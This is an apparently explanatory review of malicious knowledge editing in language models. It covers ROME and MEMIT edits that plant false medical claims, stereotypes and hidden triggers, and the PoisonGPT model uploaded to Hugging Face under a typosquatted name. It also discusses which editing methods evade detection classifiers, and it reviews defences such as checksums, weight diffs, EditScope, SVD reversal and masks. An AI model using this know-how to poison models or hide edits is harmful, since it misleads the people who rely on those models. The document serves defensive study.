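A developer who edits a model knows which facts to test afterwards, but someone who downloads a model from a public site doesn't know whether anyone has edited it. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues argue that this makes knowledge editing a serious safety risk. They give four reasons: editing has properties that suit attackers, experiments have shown harmful uses, model-sharing sites don't verify changes, and few people are aware of the problem.

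### The case for treating edits as a threat

Editing takes few resources, and free software libraries make the main methods accessible. ROME and MEMIT need one example per fact and change at most about 1% and 3.4% of a model's weights, respectively, while full fine-tuning typically takes thousands of examples and can change every weight. Editing the weights doesn't slow the model down, so measuring response times won't reveal an edit.

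The claim that edits are precise and hard to notice is less secure, because it rests partly on ROME's scores from 2022, and stricter tests have since given much lower ones. The objection that editing ruins models holds for long sequences of edits, but an attacker may need only one false fact. Youssef and colleagues reply to this objection that researchers have fixed the sudden collapses, and that other families of methods seem free of such side effects. The second part of their reply is doubtful, because MEND disturbed far more neighbouring facts than ROME did in Meng and colleagues' tests.

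The evidence of misuse comes from researchers' own experiments. Researchers have edited models to produce false medical claims and stereotypes, and in simulated conversations, edited models passed false facts on to unedited ones. Other work has used weight edits to weaken refusals or plant hidden triggers. Results have varied. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), general-purpose language models planted triggers themselves, while *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found one early method far weaker on newer models than first reported.

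Unedited models already make false and biased statements, so some would say that malicious editing introduces nothing new. Youssef and colleagues answer that many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a model with one targeted edit may not show. That is a fair point about detection, but it doesn't show that editing is more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning, which can also plant a single false claim. Editing's advantage for an attacker is mainly that it requires few resources.

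The premise about model-sharing sites has the best practical support. Anyone can modify a model and publish the result on a site such as Hugging Face, and the site doesn't check that the changes came only from the training the publisher describes. A publisher could fine-tune a model so that it summarizes news better, and also add an undisclosed edit.

In July 2023 a French start-up, Mithril Security, showed how easy this was with PoisonGPT. It used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that had released GPT-J. On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in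 publicizing the risk.

The harm such a model could do depends on who uses it. Most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights, but Youssef and colleagues argue that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could still edit a commercial model. They judge, without measuring it, that people who only read AI-written text are the most vulnerable, because these readers don't know which model produced it.

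The premise about awareness is the weakest. Youssef and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a user who notices a false answer will probably blame an ordinary AI mistake. But the studies they cite show only that people find AI-written text credible, which doesn't establish that they have never heard of malicious edits. Youssef and colleagues also found that most regulations concentrated on training and its data, although the EU's AI Act does require protection against deliberate alteration. Researchers, at least, are now more attentive. For example, Barez and colleagues devote a section of their November 2026 survey to malicious uses of interpretability.

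### Planted misinformation

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested how well false claims could be planted in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some claims contradicted common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others were obscure statements from medicine and the natural sciences, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". The researchers planted the claims with ROME, by fine-tuning one layer, or by stating them in the prompt.

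They then asked about each claim directly, in a paraphrase, and in a form that required the model to make a connection. For the vaccine claim, the connected question was what "immunizations" contain. Before the edits, the models gave the false answer at most 12% of the time. The table shows how often they gave it afterwards, in per cent, averaged over the five models:

| Method | Claim | Direct question | Paraphrase | Connected question |
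|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Common knowledge | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| ROME | Obscure | 65 | 48 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Common knowledge | 60 | 45 | 49 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Obscure | 51 | 37 | 32 |
| Statement in the prompt | Common knowledge | 92 | 77 | 85 |
| Statement in the prompt | Obscure | 89 | 83 | 53 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that false claims about common knowledge are easier to plant than obscure ones. With ROME, however, most of the difference is in the connected questions. Obscure claims did almost as well as familiar ones on direct questions and equally well on paraphrases. In two of the five models, they did better on direct questions. They probably do worse on connected questions because an edit carries over only if the model already encodes the connection, such as that immunizations are vaccines, and it encodes fewer connections for obscure terms.

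The results also depend heavily on the model. On direct questions about common knowledge, ROME succeeded 90% of the time in Llama 3 8B but only 45% in Alpaca. Fine-tuning reached 88% in Llama 3 8B, so an attacker would gain little from a specialized editing method on that model. Stating the claim in the prompt worked best overall, but the attacker must control the prompt to do this.

### One biased sentence

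Chen and colleagues also planted stereotypes, such as the claim that a poor performer in maths is female. They then described a class with one new girl and one new boy and asked for the gender of the poor performer. The description doesn't identify the poor performer, so the right answer is that the gender is unknown. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer to 92% of the questions about gender, up from 44%, and to all of those about race, up from 15%. The scores move in steps of about four percentage points, which suggests that each category had only about 25 questions.

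Planting a single sentence also changed answers on other subjects. The researchers planted sentences one at a time, five for each of five categories: gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. They measured the effects with BBQ, a large set of questions about social bias. When they used ROME to plant a sentence about gender in Llama 3 8B, the model's bias score rose for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning had similarly broad effects, but stating the sentence in the prompt had much less effect.

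Chen and colleagues' score can't establish that this is a catastrophic loss of fairness, as they call it, because it counts every answer as biased unless the model says it can't tell. If a model that always said "unknown" began picking the man half the time and the woman half the time, its bias score would rise from 0% to 100%, although it favoured neither. The planted sentences teach the model to name a group where it should say "unknown", so they may have made it more likely to guess in general. Counting how often its guesses match a stereotype would show whether it had become more biased or only more likely to guess.

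### Planted facts in multi-step questions

For EditRisk-Bench, a benchmark they released in May 2026, Mao and colleagues combined several earlier data sets. It has 1,068 false claims with single-step questions, 4,868 multi-hop questions, 127 cases of bias and 800 about unsafe behaviour. The multi-hop questions show whether a planted fact affects a model's conclusions. These are the results for false facts in Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

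| | Planted facts recalled | Single steps answered correctly | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ROME | 24 | 27 | 16 |
| After ROME | 100 | 59 | 21 |
| Before WISE | 28 | 23 | 13 |
| After WISE | 100 | 60 | 48 |

"Correct" here means consistent with the planted fact. ROME made the model repeat every planted falsehood but hardly changed the conclusions that depend on them. This limits the harm and gives users a way to check for edits. If a model names one head of state when asked directly but implies another when answering a longer question, it may have been edited. Unedited models also contradict themselves, so a contradiction alone is weak evidence of an edit.

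Edits based on facts that had changed over time carried over to the model's final answers better than edits based on invented facts. With ROME, 46% of Llama 3 8B's final answers were correct for real changes, compared with 21% for false facts. Mao and colleagues think plausible changes are easier to edit into a model. The questions about real changes were also easier, since 76% of them had only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts.

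They also report that stronger models can be easier to manipulate. With false facts in the prompt, the best method got GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to reach the planted conclusion about 70% of the time. But that rate partly measures how well a model uses the information it receives, which is normally a strength. It is also weak evidence about edited weights.

### How visible an edit is

Mao and colleagues measured stealth by how much an edited model's scores changed on four general tests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, NaturalQuestions of questions that people typed into a search engine, and GSM8K of school mathematics. NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. These are Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores, in per cent, averaged over five edits:

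| | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.2 | 33.0 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
| Misinformation planted with ROME | 61.1 | 31.9 | 99.6 | 83.9 |
| Misinformation planted by fine-tuning | 62.6 | 38.0 | 99.2 | 85.0 |

ROME lowered the first two scores by 1.1 points each, only slightly more than the typical variation between edits (0.9 points). A user who saw only these scores would have no reason to suspect an edit. The mathematics column is hard to trust, because Ikram and colleagues measured 73.5% for the same unedited model. Mao and colleagues' figures for planted bias, which the table leaves out, are identical to Chen and colleagues', so they don't independently confirm the earlier result.

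General tests are also a poor way to look for an edit, because one false answer among thousands barely changes the average. In the benchmark, ROME preserved only 42% of the same model's answers about facts that an edit should have left alone, so anyone who asked about those facts and could compare the answers with the original model's could have found the damage. Chen and colleagues found that malicious edits and helpful corrections had equally small effects on general tests, and took this as a sign that defence is hard. Their result shows that general test scores are useless for detecting malicious edits, but other evidence may still reveal an edit.

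### Checking where a model came from

The simplest defence is to download the developer's own copy. Reading the account name carefully would have exposed PoisonGPT. A user can then compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the developer's published one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight gives a completely different code. The user needs to get the correct code from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an impostor can publish a valid checksum for an edited file. A digital signature helps with this problem because only the holder of the developer's private key can produce it.

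These checks can't show that the developer's own model is free of planted facts. They also don't help with modified versions, whose files are supposed to differ from the original. If the original is public, the user can subtract its weights from those of the new version. A change confined to one matrix would be suspicious, and a single ROME edit leaves a difference of rank one. Full fine-tuning would hide that pattern among many other changes. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), which infers edited facts from weight changes, shows that an attacker can also disguise the difference itself.

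Youssef and colleagues want sites to verify that a published model really results from the training its publisher claims. They also suggest badges for publishers who declare their edits, and training methods that would cause any edit made without a private key to ruin the model. Verification would address the problem directly but could require repeating expensive training. Badges would reward honest publishers but wouldn't stop dishonest ones. The private-key method is so far only an idea.

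### Telling edited facts from unedited ones

If a user can't establish where a model came from, a classifier may reveal which of its answers come from edits. For *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), much of the same team made up to 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods. They then trained a classifier on two kinds of information: the last layer's output at the end of the prompt, and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Training took only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The F1 scores, in per cent, cover two models and two sets of facts:

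| Editing method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98 |
| MEMIT | 74–89 |
| MALMEN | 62–76 |
| MEND | 54–81 |
| No edits (control) | 46–50 |

Edits made with ROME and MEMIT stand out because the model becomes unusually confident about them. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, and MALMEN changes the probabilities only slightly. An attacker who wanted to avoid this classifier would therefore choose MEND or MALMEN, but would first have to train an extra network.

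A user can train the classifier without examples of the attacker's edits by editing a copy of the original model and training on those edits. The user can then apply it to a fine-tuned version of that model. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, this gave an F1 of 95%, compared with 97% when the training and test edits came from the same model. When the test edits also used a different set of facts, the F1 fell to between 83% and 91% for ROME and to as low as 7% for MALMEN.

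The user still has to know the original model and the editing method. Mao and colleagues likewise found that such classifiers generalize poorly to editing methods they weren't trained on. The user must also supply the list of facts to check, which is the hardest requirement to meet because the attacker could have changed any fact.

The classifier would also raise many false alarms on a long list of facts if few of them had been edited. In the tests, half of the facts were edited. The best result for ROME edits, a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%, implies that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. If an attacker had changed 10 facts out of 10,000, it would probably flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 138 unedited ones. More than 90% of the flags would be wrong, though the shortlist would still be useful for a person to check.

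### Recovering the planted answer from the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, avoid the need for a list by reading the edit from the changed matrix. Their method, EditScope, works as follows:

1. Make 600 single-fact edits to the model and save each edited matrix along with its new answer, such as "Paris".
2. Put one of these matrices into the model and give the model a fixed input of five meaningless tokens.
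3. Train the other weights in that layer so that the model outputs the new answer belonging to whichever matrix is in place.
4. Insert the suspicious matrix and read the output.

The input never changes, so the model can get the answer only from the matrix. For edits made with ROME, EditScope identified the planted answer correctly 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B. With the corrected version of ROME, accuracy ranged from 89% to almost 100%. On types of facts that weren't in the training data, accuracy was at least 85% for every model.

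The output is only the new answer, such as "Paris". This narrows the search, but the user still can't tell whether the edit changed the location of the Space Needle or a person's birthplace. The main experiments also assume that the model has a single rank-one edit and that the user knows which matrix to examine.

EditScope doesn't use the original matrix directly, but its training edits start from it. So a user who can make those edits already has the original and could subtract it from the suspicious matrix. EditScope would be most valuable when someone has both fine-tuned and edited a model and no clean copy exists, which is a harder test than the one it passed.

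### Reversing an edit

To undo an edit, Youssef and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components ordered by strength, and remove the strongest components. Suppose the original matrix has components of strength 3, 2 and 1, and an edit adds a separate component of strength 10. Removing the strongest component removes the edit and nothing else. If the edit had a strength of 2.5, the same step would remove the original component of strength 3 and leave the edit in place.

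In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix is almost identical in direction to ROME's update (a similarity of 0.98). In Llama 3 8B the similarity is only 0.20, so the edit is spread over several components. The researchers tested 310 edits, and counted one as reversed if the model's next token was the same as before the edit:

| Model | Reversed after removing 1 component | Reversed after removing 15 | Planted answer remains after removing 15 |
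|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 25% |

The method removes the planted answer more reliably than it restores the original one. It needs no training and no information about the edited fact, but it works much worse on the newest model tested. In Llama 3 8B, removing the components didn't lower the edited model's scores on six general language tests.

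The same procedure can give some indication of whether a matrix has been edited. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 components and recorded how the model continued 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages. With GPT-J, each passage had an average of 1.4 different continuations if the matrix was unedited and 2.5 if it was edited. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.4 and 1.8. The test requires no list of suspected facts, but users can't work out from these averages how often it would be wrong about a particular model.

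### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights matched with a one and sets the others to zero. If each edit relied on its own weights, a mask that reversed some edits would reverse few new ones.

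For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits covering ten types of facts, then trained a single mask on all the edited matrices while keeping the weights themselves fixed. The training minimized

β × KL + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − m)

KL measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the unedited model's, β scales this term, and s is the share of weights the mask deletes. The margin m is ln P(old answer) − ln P(new answer). The last term becomes zero once m reaches 3, when the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one. For MEMIT, 1,000 facts were inserted at once and the mask was trained on only one of the edited layers.

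They then applied each mask to new edits that had played no part in its training. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is more probable than the new one:

| Method and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | New edits reversed | Original top prediction restored | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
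| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Without a mask, the old answer was more probable in at most 7% of cases. For ten types of facts that were absent from training, the ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

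In GPT-2 XL, the learned mask concentrated on a few of the layer's output dimensions, and deleted three quarters of the weights for one of them. Only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most. Deleting weights strictly by the size of the change meant deleting 30% of the matrix to reverse 90% of edits, and requires the original weights for comparison.

#### Hidden or erased?

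A mask can't contain the old answers to facts it never saw in training, so when it restores them, they must come from the weights that remain. Holmov and colleagues therefore conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. Their evidence is convincing for most of the edits they tested. The conclusion also fits ROME's formula, which adds a new term to the old matrix, and Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a model can hold a fact in many layers. The evidence is weaker for the 18% to 32% of new edits that the masks didn't reverse, since those facts could be erased or still present but harder to recover.

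To see how the suppression works, the researchers split the answer's logit into the contributions of attention and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers then added much more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the rise in attention's contribution came mainly in layers 19 to 21. Until that point, the later MLP layers behaved much the same for edited and original facts. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

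Holmov and colleagues call this "overattention", but their measurement doesn't show that heads attend more to the edited subject. If an edit makes the vector at the subject's position ten times larger in some direction, a head with unchanged attention weights may copy ten times as much of it. Other researchers have found excessive attention weights in edited models, so both effects may occur. Recording the attention weights on the same prompts would show how much each contributes.

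Keeping the mask active while making new ROME edits lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%. The paper presents this as proof that edits need the masked weights. Most edits did fail without them, but more than a third still worked, so the model has other ways to produce an edited fact. Repeating the test with random masks of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer.

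If edits only hide facts, they are easier to reverse than an edited model's behaviour suggests. This also makes ROME and MEMIT a poor choice for removing private or dangerous information, because someone with the weights may be able to recover it. It may also help explain why planted facts rarely change a model's conclusions, since much of the old knowledge is still available to later layers.

To work as a defence, a mask has to match the model, the editing method and the layer. Training one on a data-centre GPU took about 40 hours for ROME and 15 for MEMIT, but everyone using the same model could then share it. Holmov and colleagues did not test masking on AlphaEdit, MEND or MALMEN. Masking can also reduce a model's general ability somewhat. For example, it raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 after MEMIT edits.

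### Further fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune the models they download, but the evidence is mixed on whether this removes planted facts. Youssef and colleagues' position paper cites an early experiment in which malicious edits survived fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that training with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to the weights, gave some protection against a weight-editing attack. Almost all of the benefit came from the general shift in the weights rather than from the safety prompt that the defence was designed around. Some of the other defences tested lowered normal accuracy considerably, and one may have made editing more effective.

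Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable cure when nobody knows what the edit was, because training on unrelated text does not directly correct a false claim about vaccines, for example. A user who has found a specific falsehood can train the model against it and then test paraphrases and indirect questions.
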